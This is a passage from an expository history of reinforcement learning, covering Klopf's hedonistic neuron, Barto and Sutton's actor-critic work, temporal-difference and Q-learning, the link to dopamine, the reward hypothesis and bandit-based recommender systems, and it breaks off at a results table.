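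Klopf took the timing from experiments on Pavlovian conditioning. Reinforcement works best about 400 milliseconds after the neuron fires and has no effect if it arrives at the same moment or more than a few seconds later. He added a rule that a synapse can't change if it also delivers the reinforcement, which he called zerosetting. Without this rule, an input that kept repeating would reinforce itself whatever the consequences.

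In Donald Hebb's theory, the best-known alternative, a synapse gets stronger whenever it repeatedly helps to make a neuron fire, regardless of what happens afterwards. As Klopf acknowledged, Minsky's and Farley and Clark's networks already made the change depend on what came afterwards, but they delivered reward and punishment through special channels. Klopf removed these channels and let ordinary excitation serve as reward and inhibition as punishment. Any input could then reward an earlier response and also prompt the next one, which would let a neuron learn chains of events.

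Klopf's best evidence came from experiments in which physiologists passed weak currents through the brains of animals. In rats, five to ten minutes of depolarising current made nearby neurons fire more often for up to five hours after the current stopped, and the opposite current made them fire less, both as Klopf's rule predicts. But Jan Bureš and Olga Burešová had tried to condition nearly 250 single neurons in rats, and about half of those that changed did the opposite of what the rule predicts. Klopf suggested that the artificial current might be responsible. He kept a single type of neuron in his theory but conceded that it would need a second type if the result held up.

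### From neurons back to nations

Section 5 of the report extends the theory to societies. Klopf reasoned that if neurons and brains are heterostats, then families, cities and nations probably are too, and that they maximise the total pleasure of their members minus the pain. He added that one part of a system usually controls the rest and maximises only its own pleasure, as in a dictatorship. In a perfect democracy, whatever is best for each part is also best for the whole. Klopf thought the brain was organised more like a dictatorship and wondered whether this made dictatorships more stable, but he warned that the comparison might not hold.

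Klopf also drew practical advice from the theory. He argued that people do what is best for their society only when it is also best for themselves, so a society should arrange for the two to coincide. In his view, governments mostly punish, and the services they provide in return for taxes are not rewards because people receive them however they behave. He thought companies were more effective because they use promotions, raises and prestige as well as the threat of dismissal. He suggested that governments leave detailed decisions to lower levels and reward results, as he believed the upper levels of the brain do. He also thought nations might one day join in a single heterostatic system.

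Klopf bases none of this section on data about societies. The resemblance between brains and societies can't support his theory either, because he assumed that resemblance at the start. His advice on incentives is more sensible, but Skinner had already argued for more positive reinforcement in social institutions, and Klopf cited him for it.

Barto and Sutton later made a similar but more general point about incentives. Someone who knows a system's goal and controls enough of its inputs can arrange its surroundings so that it does useful work for them while pursuing its own goal. In the same chapter they gave an early description of engagement optimisation. They wrote that American television had become an almost explicit attempt to maximise one number, the Nielsen rating. Programmers exaggerated the features of a hit from one series to the next, or combined features of several hits into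 a new show.

### The Amherst project

By the mid-1970s Klopf was unhappy with machine learning because he thought it had turned into pattern recognition and lost the idea of a learner that acts, as Sutton recalls in Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. He persuaded the Air Force to pay for an assessment of his theory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, starting in 1977. Three professors, Michael Arbib, William Kilmer and Nico Spinelli, led the project and hired Andrew Barto, who had recently finished a doctorate in computer science.

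Richard Sutton was studying psychology at Stanford and had been reading everything in the library on learning machines. He knew that animals do things to get rewards, and Klopf was the only author he found who wrote about that, according to *A Rewarding Line of Work* in Communications of the ACM. Sutton wrote to Klopf, they met for lunch, and in 1978 Sutton joined the project as a graduate student. The professors left Sutton and Barto largely alone, and the Air Force asked only for reports. Barto later said Klopf's idea had seemed "kind of a crazy" one, since most people then treated neurons as simple logic gates.

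Klopf was the Air Force's project engineer for the assessment, so it was not fully independent. Even so, the final report changed his theory a good deal.

Barto and Sutton kept the idea that the parts of a learning system should themselves pursue goals, maximising reward instead of correcting errors. They also kept eligibility, which lets a delayed reward affect the connections that contributed to an earlier action. They concluded that nobody had yet built networks of components that could both search for good actions and match them to situations. Control engineers had, however, already built single systems that did both.

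Klopf's use of excitation as reward was dropped first, because it made the simulated neurons unstable. Suppose a neuron receives random inputs that its firing doesn't affect. By chance, a little extra excitation arrives after it fires, and its synapses become more excitatory. The same random inputs now produce more excitation, which counts as more reward, and this repeats until the synapses reach their limits, even though the neuron has learned nothing about its surroundings.

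Barto and Sutton's solution was to treat the *change* in excitation as the reward:

$$\Delta w_i = c\,\dot{s}\,\overline{x_i y}.$$

Here $\dot{s}$ is the recent change in the neuron's total weighted input, $x_i$ is the signal at synapse $i$, $y$ is the neuron's output and $c$ sets the speed of learning. The bar denotes a fading average over the recent past, so the eligibility, $\overline{x_i y}$, is large if the synapse was active when the neuron recently fired. Under the new rule, a constant level of excitation produces no learning, however high it is. The rule also fits animal behaviour better, since an animal will repeat an action that ends a punishment, even if nothing pleasant follows.

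The change made zerosetting unnecessary, and Barto and Sutton had other reasons to drop it. Most neurons probably fire more often than once every 400 milliseconds, so under zerosetting their synapses would rarely be eligible. Klopf's timing was also wrong for learning from consequences. Animals learn better the sooner a reward follows their action, with no dip at very short delays, so from 1979 the models used an eligibility that starts at its peak and then fades.

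Klopf's decision to do without a special reward channel caused another problem. If a neuron should stay silent but is rewarded for doing so with excitation, the reward pushes it to fire. For this reason, some of Barto and Sutton's simulated neurons did worse at simple tasks than neurons with a separate input for reward. The report left open whether Klopf's more general scheme had advantages that would make up for this, but the simulations that worked best used a separate reward signal.

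### An actor and a critic

A separate reward signal still left the learner with the problem of judging whether a reward was good or bad for the circumstances. Imagine that one situation usually pays 2 points and another usually pays 8. When the learner passes from the first to the second, its reward jumps by 6, and a rule that responds to changes in reward will credit whatever it did last. Barto and Sutton therefore added a second set of connections that learns to predict the reward $p$ in each situation. The action-choosing connections then change according to the difference between the actual reward $z$ and the prediction:

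$$\Delta w_i = c\,(z - p)\,\overline{x_i y}.$$

Where 8 is the normal reward, a reward of 8 now changes nothing, while a reward of 9 strengthens the action that led to it. The 1981 report called the two parts the actor and the predictor. It also proposed a version in which a rise in the prediction counts as a reward, even if no actual reward has arrived yet.

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, applied this idea to a problem that Michie had worked on. A pole is hinged to a cart on a short track, and the learner tries to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. In 1968, Michie and R. A. Chambers had written a program for this problem called BOXES, which works much like MENACE. It divides the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation of the pole into 162 combinations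 and keeps a separate record for each. The only feedback is a failure signal when the pole falls or the cart runs off the track. BOXES records how long it lasted after each push to the left or right, and prefers the direction that has led to longer runs.

The weakness of this method is that the program learns only when it fails, which may be long after the push that caused the failure. The 1983 system had two neuron-like elements. The associative search element, or actor, chose the pushes. The adaptive critic element, or critic, learned to predict failure from the current state, using an early form of temporal-difference learning. Suppose the critic's prediction is −0.6 when the pole is leaning badly. If a push brings the pole back to a state where the prediction is −0.2, the improvement of 0.4 acts as an immediate reward for that push. The actor can therefore learn from every push, although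 the only real feedback is still a failure that may never come.

This is Hull's secondary reinforcement built into a machine, with punishment in place of reward.

### What happened to the hedonistic neuron

"Not all of Klopf's theory withstood our examination", Barto writes in Communications of the ACM, though he and Sutton dedicated the second edition of their textbook to Klopf's memory. Researchers who used the theory to build learning machines dropped zerosetting, the shared channel for signals and rewards, and the equation of excitation with pleasure. The later algorithms don't depend on Klopf's claim that a neuron feels pleasure when it depolarises.

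In the preface to his 1982 book *The Hedonistic Neuron*, Klopf said he was far from having shown that his theory of neurons as hedonists was valid, and that it would need difficult experiments on neurons. *Review of "The Hedonistic Neuron"* (1983) quotes the preface at length.

The main discoveries since then have not confirmed Klopf's idea. Experiments in the 1980s and 1990s showed that neurons releasing dopamine fire in bursts when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Neuroscientists now widely believe that these bursts signal to other parts of the brain how far a reward differed from the prediction. That is much closer to the 1983 critic, which sends out a special teaching signal, than to Klopf's neuron, which learns without one.

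Barto still considers the idea plausible. He cites a 2018 experiment by Vivek Athalye and colleagues, who triggered dopamine neurons in mice whenever a monitored group of neurons produced a chosen pattern of activity. The pattern became more frequent, as it would if each neuron followed its own law of effect, but Barto notes that the result has other possible explanations.

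## The formal framework of Sutton and Barto, 1957 to the present

Sutton and Barto trace modern RL to three lines of research that ran largely separately until the 1980s. Trial-and-error learning came from psychology and reached them through Klopf. Optimal control came from mathematicians and engineers who wanted to calculate the best way to run a system they already understood. Temporal-difference learning, a smaller line, improves a prediction by comparing it with a later one. The pole-balancing system of 1983 combined trial and error with temporal differences. A theory from optimal control, already 25 years old, explained why the system worked, though at the time it seemed unconnected to any existing theory.

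### Bellman's equation

In the mid-1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman was studying how to control systems in which decisions have delayed effects. He defined the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. In 1957 he introduced the MDP, which allows for chance. For a learner that follows policy $\pi$, the Bellman equation is

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\bigr].$$

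The bracket contains the reward $r$ from one possible outcome, plus the value of the next state $s'$ multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. The chance of that outcome after action $a$ in state $s$ is $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, so the inner sum is an average over the possible outcomes. The outer sum averages over the actions, weighting each by the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the policy picks it.

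Suppose the video app plays a recipe with probability 0.7 and a travel film with probability 0.3. The user always watches the recipe for 4 minutes and ends up in a state worth 10. She is equally likely to watch the travel film for 6 minutes and end up in a state worth 20, or to close the app at once. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the recipe is worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 and the film is worth 0.5 × (6 + 0.9 × 20) = 12. The current state is therefore worth 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 12 = 12.7.

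A state's value can be lower or higher than its immediate reward. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a learner wanders at random over a grid of 25 squares, with $\gamma$ again at 0.9. Any move from one special square earns 10 points, but that square's value is only 8.8, because the learner lands near an edge, where it loses a point each time it bumps into the wall. Any move from another square earns 5 points, and that square's value is 5.3, because the learner lands somewhere with better prospects.

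For the best possible policy, the average over actions becomes a maximum:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\bigr].$$

If 10 and 20 are the highest values the app could achieve from those next states, it should always play the recipe, and the current state is worth 13.

Bellman called his methods for solving such problems dynamic programming. In their simplest form, they start from the last decision and work backwards. They require every transition probability, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state, a problem Bellman called "the curse of dimensionality". An animal or an app has to learn without these probabilities, from events in the order they happen. Sutton and Barto think this difference helps explain why researchers were slow to connect dynamic programming with learning, though the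 main reason was probably that the two fields had different goals and little contact.

### Samuel's checkers player and the credit-assignment problem

In 1961 Minsky described what he called the credit-assignment problem, which is how a learner should divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that may have contributed to it. MENACE credited every move in a winning game equally. Arthur Samuel had already found a better method for checkers (draughts).

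Samuel wrote his first checkers program in 1952, completed a learning version in 1955 and demonstrated it on television in 1956. The program scored each position with a weighted sum of features, the most important being its advantage in pieces. To choose a move, it looked ahead, scored the positions it might reach and worked backwards, assuming that each side would make its best move. This gave the current position a "backed-up score". The program then adjusted its weights to bring its score for the previous position closer to the new backed-up score. It could therefore credit a good move on the next turn, long before the game ended.

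Sutton and Barto point out that Samuel's method gave no reward for winning, so his adjustments only made the scores consistent with one another. A program could achieve this by giving every position the same score, which would be useless for choosing moves. Samuel saw the danger and fixed the weight on piece advantage, a good proxy for winning, but the other weights could still cancel its effect. In long runs of self-play the program sometimes got worse, and he had to set its largest weight to zero to correct this. Fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable".

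Minsky noticed that Samuel's method resembled secondary reinforcement, although Samuel had not mentioned psychology. Samuel's method and Bellman's dynamic programming both passed values back from later states to earlier ones in the 1950s, and Barto was surprised to find no sign that the two men knew of each other's work.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Psychologists arrived at the idea of prediction errors through an experiment in which animals fail to learn. An experimenter repeatedly plays a tone before blowing a puff of air at a rabbit's eye, until the rabbit closes its inner eyelid at the sound. The experimenter then adds a light, so that the tone and light together precede the puff. When the light later appears alone, the rabbit hardly responds. Rabbits that weren't first trained with the tone learn about the light normally. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and it shows that an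 animal can fail to learn about a stimulus even when something important regularly follows it.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only when events surprise them. In their model, each stimulus $i$ has an associative strength $V_i$, and the animal's prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the stimuli present. After each trial, the strength of each of these stimuli changes by

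$$\Delta V_i = \alpha\,\Bigl(R - \sum_j V_j\Bigr),$$

where $R$ is the size of the outcome and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. (Rescorla and Wagner let $\alpha$ depend on the stimulus and the outcome.) Let $R$ be 1 for the air puff. If the tone has already reached a strength of 1, the error is zero when the light joins it, so the light gains nothing. If both start at zero and learn at the same speed, each ends up at 0.5.

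The Rescorla-Wagner rule is essentially the Widrow-Hoff rule from engineering, with the outcome as the correct answer. Its main limitation is that it treats a whole trial as a single moment. In one experiment, Pavlov's assistant trained a dog to salivate at the sound of a metronome, then showed it a black square before the metronome without giving it any food. After ten such trials, the dog salivated at the square. The rule cannot explain this, because it predicts that the square should gain no strength when $R$ is zero in all ten trials.

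### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton extended the rule by applying it at every moment instead of once per trial, and by treating a change in the prediction as if it were an outcome. The simplest form of TD learning is

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,\bigr].$$

The expression in brackets is the TD error. It equals the reward just received plus the discounted prediction from the new state, minus the old prediction. The first two terms also appear in the brackets of Bellman's equation, which averages them over every possible next state. TD learning uses only the next state that occurred, so it doesn't need to know the probability of each state.

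Suppose a learner passes through state A and then state B, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving B. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.5, there is no discounting, both values start at 0, and the learner updates each state as it leaves it. On the first pass, it leaves A without a reward and arrives in B, which still has a value of 0, so A stays at 0. It then leaves B and receives 1 where it had predicted 0, so B rises halfway, to 0.5. On the second pass, A moves halfway towards B's value, to 0.25, and B rises to 0.75. After a third pass, A is at 0.5 and B at 0.875. Both values approach 1, and the reward affects A's value only through B's.

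TD learning is slower here than waiting until the end and moving each state's value halfway towards the actual return, which would put A at 0.5 after one pass. The advantage of TD learning appears when outcomes vary, as in another of Sutton and Barto's examples. A learner has seen eight episodes. State B occurred in all of them, followed by a reward of 1 in six and 0 in two. State A occurred only once, leading to B and then to a reward of 0. Averaging the returns that followed A gives it a value of 0. But TD learning, applied repeatedly to the same eight episodes, gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B and B is worth 0.75 on average. That is the better forecast if what happens after B doesn't depend on how the learner got there.

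TD learning also doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. A driver who expected to be home in 30 minutes and is stuck in traffic after 25 can revise the estimate immediately. TD methods have usually learned faster than methods that wait for the full return, but when Sutton and Barto published their second edition, nobody had proved that they necessarily do.

As a theory of animal learning, TD learning explains the dog's response to the black square. The metronome already predicts food, so when it starts, the dog's prediction of food rises, and this rise strengthens the response to the square. The theory also made an untested prediction about blocking experiments. If the added stimulus begins *before* the familiar one, the animal should learn about it after all, and the familiar one should lose strength. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed this in rabbits in 1987, which is stronger evidence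 for the theory than a good fit to old data.

In 1988, Sutton presented TD learning as a general method of prediction. He and Barto had discovered in 1981 that Ian Witten published its simplest form in 1977, as part of a controller for MDPs.

### Watkins and Q-learning

The link with Bellman came about partly by chance, as Christopher Watkins recalls in *Reinforcement Learning: some history*. In 1987 he was working for Philips in England, with an unfinished doctorate, when the company sent him to a machine learning workshop in California. Bored by one talk, he interrupted to ask whether the speaker had worked on animal learning. The speaker replied that it had "all been done". Sutton liked the question and gave Watkins some of his papers, including the one on pole balancing, which Watkins read repeatedly on the flight home. He felt sure some theory must explain why the algorithm worked, and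 he found it in the company library, in a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus.

The book assumed that the engineer knew the whole MDP. Watkins wondered what a small animal could do if it lived inside one and had to explore it state by state. His answer, in his 1989 thesis, was Q-learning:

$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) - Q(S_t, A_t)\,\bigr].$$

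Here $Q(s,a)$ is the learner's estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the video app estimates that playing a trailer is worth 2 minutes. The user watches it for 1 minute, and the best video to play next has an estimate of 9 minutes. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 8.1 = 9.1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the estimate for the trailer rises from 2 to 5.55 minutes, because the trailer led to a series she may watch for much longer.

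The maximum makes this off-policy learning, meaning that the learner can behave in one way, even at random, while learning the values of the best policy. To converge on those values, it has to keep trying every action in every state, and $\alpha$ has to shrink at a suitable rate. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, pointed out a gap in Watkins's proof of convergence, and the two published a corrected proof in 1992.

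Learning about the best policy while following another can reduce the reward collected during learning, which Sutton and Barto illustrate with a walk along a cliff. Each step loses 1 point and falling off loses 100. A Q-learner that makes a random move one time in ten learns to prefer the shortest path, along the edge, which is the best path for a walker that never makes random moves. Its own random moves therefore keep sending it over the edge. A related algorithm called Sarsa uses the value of the action the learner takes next, so it learns to walk further from the edge and scores higher while it is still exploring. Q-learning also tends to overrate actions, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

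In 1992 Gerald Tesauro used TD learning to train a neural network, TD-Gammon, on backgammon games it played against itself. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, and Barto estimated that conventional dynamic programming would have needed over 1,000 years for a single pass through them on the fastest computers of the day. TD-Gammon instead learned from the positions that came up in its games. After about 300,000 games, a version with almost no built-in knowledge of strategy matched the best earlier programs. Later versions, with expert features and some lookahead, played about as well as the best humans, who adopted some of the program's opening moves.

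### REINFORCE

Q-learning picks actions by comparing their estimated values. In 1992 Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, a method that adjusts the policy directly. The policy depends on a set of numbers $\theta$, such as the connection strengths in a neural network, and after each episode the learner updates them for every action it took:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta).$$

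The gradient, $\nabla \ln \pi$, is the direction in which changing $\theta$ most increases the probability of the action taken. The learner moves $\theta$ in that direction in proportion to the return $G_t$, so actions followed by high returns gain the most probability. The logarithm makes the step larger for rare actions, which stops common actions from dominating just because the learner takes them more often.

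Suppose the app chooses between two videos, and the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. With $\theta$ at 0, each has a probability of 50%. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the app plays the first video, a return of 5 raises its probability to about 56%, and a return of 1 raises it to about 51%. Any positive return makes the video more likely, even a disappointing one, and the app comes to favour the better video only because that video gains more over many trials. Subtracting a prediction from the return, as Barto and Sutton's 1981 actor did with immediate rewards, makes the updates less noisy.

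REINFORCE is probably the closest of these algorithms to Thorndike's law of effect. It can also learn to mix actions in particular proportions, as a poker player must when bluffing, which is difficult for methods that always pick the action with the highest value. However, it can learn slowly because returns vary a lot from one episode to the next.

### Dopamine neurons and the TD error

Surprising support for TD learning came from neuroscience. In the 1980s and 1990s Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys while the animals received drops of fruit juice, sometimes after a signal such as a light. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once a monkey had learned that the light came before the juice, the neurons fired when the light came on and no longer when the juice arrived. If the experimenters then withheld the juice, the firing dropped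 below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due.

Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski explained these results with TD learning in 1996, and Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued for the same explanation in a well-known paper the following year. Suppose the juice has a reward of 1 and there is no discounting. When juice arrives unexpectedly, the TD error is 1. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now occurs at the light. The animal fully predicts the juice, so the error is 0 when it arrives and −1 if it doesn't. Neurons that signalled the reward itself would have kept firing at the juice. Barto stresses that he and Sutton developed the algorithm without knowing how these neurons behave, so they could not have designed it to fit.

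The fit depended on some assumptions. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so the modellers treated the normal rate as zero error. To get the timing right, they also gave the simulated animal a separate internal signal for each moment after the light, like a precise clock. Sutton and Barto consider this unrealistic as a description of the brain.

Later experiments tested whether the bursts cause learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light-sensitive proteins to trigger dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment. The reward was already predictable, so the rats should have learned nothing about the added stimulus. They did learn about it when given an artificial burst at the time of the reward, as expected if the burst acts as a prediction error. But Sutton and Barto note that such experiments don't show that the signal is specifically a TD error. They add that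 different groups of dopamine neurons respond differently, that dopamine has other functions, and that its role in punishment remains controversial. In fruit flies, bursts in at least some dopamine neurons act like an electric shock.

An older view held that dopamine signals reward itself. It goes back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. If dopamine bursts instead signal prediction errors, a pleasure the animal fully expects should produce no burst.

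### Can one number express a goal?

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward Is Enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, to minimise hunger, a squirrel needs to see, remember where it buried its nuts and plan for winter.

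These claims need different evidence. The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can describe, while *Reward Is Enough* concerns which abilities maximising a reward would produce. Even if the perfect squirrel needs a good memory, a learner might not acquire one from hunger alone in a reasonable time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues call for research on whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

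Their main result on the narrower claim is a proof that some tasks have no suitable reward function if the reward can depend only on the current state and action. Suppose an app should show news in the morning and sport in the evening, or the other way round, but never the same thing both times. Let the rewards for news and sport be $n_1$ and $s_1$ in the morning, and $n_2$ and $s_2$ in the evening. Both good plans, $n_1 + s_2$ and $s_1 + n_2$, would have to score higher than both bad plans, $n_1 + n_2$ and $s_1 + s_2$. This is impossible because the two good plans have the same combined total as the two bad ones. The designer can solve the problem by including the morning's choice in the evening's state.

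Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a reward and a discount factor can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

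- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

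The fifth axiom, which is new, concerns time. Putting the same experience before two possible futures must multiply the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which becomes the discount factor for that step. The news and sport example breaks this axiom because showing news in the morning reverses the preference for the evening.

Some ordinary goals break the other axioms. Suppose a company wants as much viewing as possible, provided that expected complaints don't exceed 2 a day. Feed A gets 30 minutes of viewing per user and 1 complaint, while feed B gets 50 minutes and 3 complaints, so the company prefers A. Now suppose it tosses a coin each morning and on tails shows feed C, which gets 10 minutes and no complaints. Feed B now averages 30 minutes and 1.5 complaints, which is within the limit, while feed A averages only 20 minutes. The company now prefers B, which violates independence.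 Bowling and colleagues give a similar abstract example, and also show that a goal of high returns with little variation can break the fifth axiom, though a designer can fix this by adding information to the state.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the hypothesis with launching much of the field's successful research, but points out that accepting it means rejecting two kinds of goal that the axioms exclude. Some values may be incomparable, so that neither is better and they aren't equal. Justice and mercy are a common example, and completeness rules such cases out. Other values may be incommensurable, with no common scale. Someone who would not accept any risk to a child's safety for any amount of entertainment has preferences that violate continuity.

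The remaining disagreement is largely about what counts as a goal. A defender can say that someone who can't rank justice and mercy hasn't finished deciding what they want, while a critic can reply that many people will never rank such goals. The theorem shows only that a suitable reward exists, which is a more pressing problem for a company building a recommender. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for constructing the reward from preferences, but someone has to supply the preferences first.

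### What is left of hedonism

Bentham proposed to measure a pleasure by, among other things, its intensity, its certainty, how soon it comes and how likely it is to lead to further pleasures. In RL, these correspond roughly to the size of the reward, the expected value, the discount factor and the value function. But psychological hedonism was a claim about people that could turn out to be false, whereas engineers build RL algorithms to increase reward, and the mathematics does not require the learner to feel anything.

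Even the distinction between pleasure and pain partly disappears. If a task never ends, adding 10 to every reward raises all the values by the same amount, so the best policy is the same whether the rewards are −1 and 0 or 9 and 10. If the learner can affect when the task ends, adding a constant can change the best policy. A robot that loses a point for every step in a maze learns to get out quickly, while one that gains a point for every step does best by staying inside. Rewarding a video app for each minute watched likewise favours whatever keeps the session going.

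Sutton and Barto think animals are unlikely to have one master reward signal. They treat the single-number reward in their equations as a summary of many signals in the brain that assess sensations and states.

Whose goal the reward represents matters most for later applications. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a learner with its own preferences from one that receives a signal based on its designer's preferences. Recommender systems are of the second kind, so the user's pleasure enters the reward only if the company chooses to estimate it.

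### The textbook, the Turing Award and the "era of experience"

Sutton and Barto published the first edition of their textbook in 1998. They began the second in 2012 and published it in 2018, at about twice the length. It added chapters on psychology and neuroscience and much more material on off-policy learning. Its case studies include Atari games, the Go program AlphaGo and personalised web services.

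In March 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery announced that Barto and Sutton had won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Watkins credits the field's success to their "long careful leadership and bounding enthusiasm".

Sutton has continued to argue that machines should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Silver wrote that learning from human data was reaching its limits and that the next AI systems would learn mostly from experience. Their rewards would be based on measurements of the world instead of human judgments of their answers. If a user wanted to get fitter, for example, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Each of these is a proxy for fitness, and a system could raise the step count of someone who ought to be resting. Silver and Sutton suggested adjusting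 the reward over time based on user feedback, such as how satisfied the user is.

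## Clicks as reward: bandits and lifetime value, 2005 to 2016

A click is one of the easiest measurements of a person's response to collect, and companies were learning from clicks on their websites long before Silver and Sutton's "era of experience". Sutton and Barto describe A/B testing, a method long used in marketing, as a simple type of RL. In an A/B test, a company shows version A of a web page to some visitors and version B to others, and keeps the version that gets more clicks. The two versions are the actions and each click is a reward of 1, so the test is a bandit problem with two levers.

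Scott (2010), a statistician at Google, thought online products were especially well suited to bandit experiments because designers can easily vary them and users respond quickly.

An ordinary A/B test loses some clicks. Suppose visitors click on A 5% of the time and on B 4%. A test that sends 10,000 visitors to each version gets about 900 clicks, 100 fewer than if everyone had seen A. A bandit algorithm reduces the loss by sending more visitors to A as evidence grows that A is better. According to Adobe (2016), its Target software has offered this since 2015 under the name "auto-allocate".

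Both methods are used to find the one version that works best on average. They don't personalise the page or account for what a visitor will do next week. Researchers worked on both problems, and made the first serious attempt at planning ahead surprisingly early.

### A bookshop that planned ahead

Shani, Heckerman and Brafman (2005), in *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, argued that recommendation should be modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP) because each recommendation has later consequences. In one of their examples, an electronics shop can recommend a video recorder, which the customer would buy with probability 0.6, or a video camera, which she would buy with probability 0.5. The camera may be the better choice because people who buy cameras go on to buy accessories.

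They built a system for Mitos, an Israeli online bookshop with over 15,000 items. The state was the last one to three items in a customer's basket, the action was a list of three recommendations, and the reward was the shop's profit. The system always put the item with the highest estimated value first and chose the other two partly at random, so that it kept exploring.

Shani and colleagues ruled out standard RL because they thought no commercial site would accept its random initial behaviour and slow learning. Instead, they estimated the transition probabilities from earlier purchases, assumed that recommending a book makes people more likely to buy it, and calculated a policy by dynamic programming. The shop updated the probabilities every two or three weeks.

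In a live trial, about half of the buyers got recommendations from the MDP and the rest got them from a model that only predicted the next purchase. Average profit per session was 28% higher with the MDP, excluding the first item in each session, which customers chose without help. A gap that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence. A simulation by the same researchers also suggests that the true gain was much smaller. The best policy in the simulation earned 118.5 shekels per session, while recommending whatever the customer was most likely to buy earned 117.0. The simulation assumed that the MDP was accurate, which should have favoured the policy that planned ahead.

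The evidence that recommendations work at all is stronger. When the owner switched them off for a week, profit per session was 17% lower than in the following week, although the two weeks may have differed in other ways.

### LinUCB

Yahoo's researchers ignored long-term effects and concentrated on personalisation. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, wanted to choose the main story on Yahoo's front page, then one of the most visited pages on the internet. Editors refreshed the pool of articles every hour. Many recommender systems of the time matched people with similar histories, but new articles and many visitors had no history to use.

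They treated the task as a contextual bandit problem in which a click earns a reward of 1. Their algorithm, LinUCB, is named after its linear estimate and its "upper confidence bound", the highest click probability that is still plausible given the data. In its simpler form it has four steps:

1. Describe the visitor by a short list of numbers, $x$. Yahoo used six. Five measured how closely she resembled each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and the sixth was always 1.
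2. For each article $a$, estimate the probability that she will click as a weighted sum of these numbers, $x^\top \hat\theta_a$. The weights $\hat\theta_a$ come from earlier visitors' responses to that article.
3. Add a bonus that is large if few similar visitors have seen the article.
4. Show the article with the highest total, then use her response to update that article's weights and bonus.

The total for each article is

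$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}.$$

The matrix $A_a$ summarises which kinds of visitor have already seen article $a$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the algorithm explores. If $r$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the calculation uses

$$A_a = I + \sum x x^\top, \qquad \hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1}\sum r\,x,$$

where the sums run over everyone who has seen the article and $I$ is the identity matrix.

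The formula is simple if every visitor belongs to exactly one group. If $n$ members of a group have seen an article and $c$ of them clicked, the estimate is $c/(n+1)$ and the bonus is $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.4. An old article has been seen by 399 sports fans, of whom 40 clicked, and a new one by 24, of whom 2 clicked. The old article gets 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12, and the new one gets 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. LinUCB therefore shows the next sports fan the new article, although its estimated click probability is lower. If the new article gets only two more clicks in its next 34 showings, its total drops just below 0.12 and the algorithm goes back to the old one.

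LinUCB explores more selectively than an algorithm that picks articles at random a fixed fraction of the time. It mostly tries articles it has little data on, while random exploration keeps showing ones that have already failed with hundreds of similar readers.

### The Yahoo results

The data came from May 2009, when Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to a random sample of its visitors. Li and colleagues used one day, with about 4.7 million events, to tune each algorithm, and a later week, with about 36 million events, to compare them. They assumed that Yahoo would let an algorithm explore on a small part of its traffic and would show everyone else the article with the highest estimated click rate. These are the results for that larger group, with all the data available for learning:

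| Algorithm | Uses visitor information | Click rate relative to random choice | Gain over the basic bandit |
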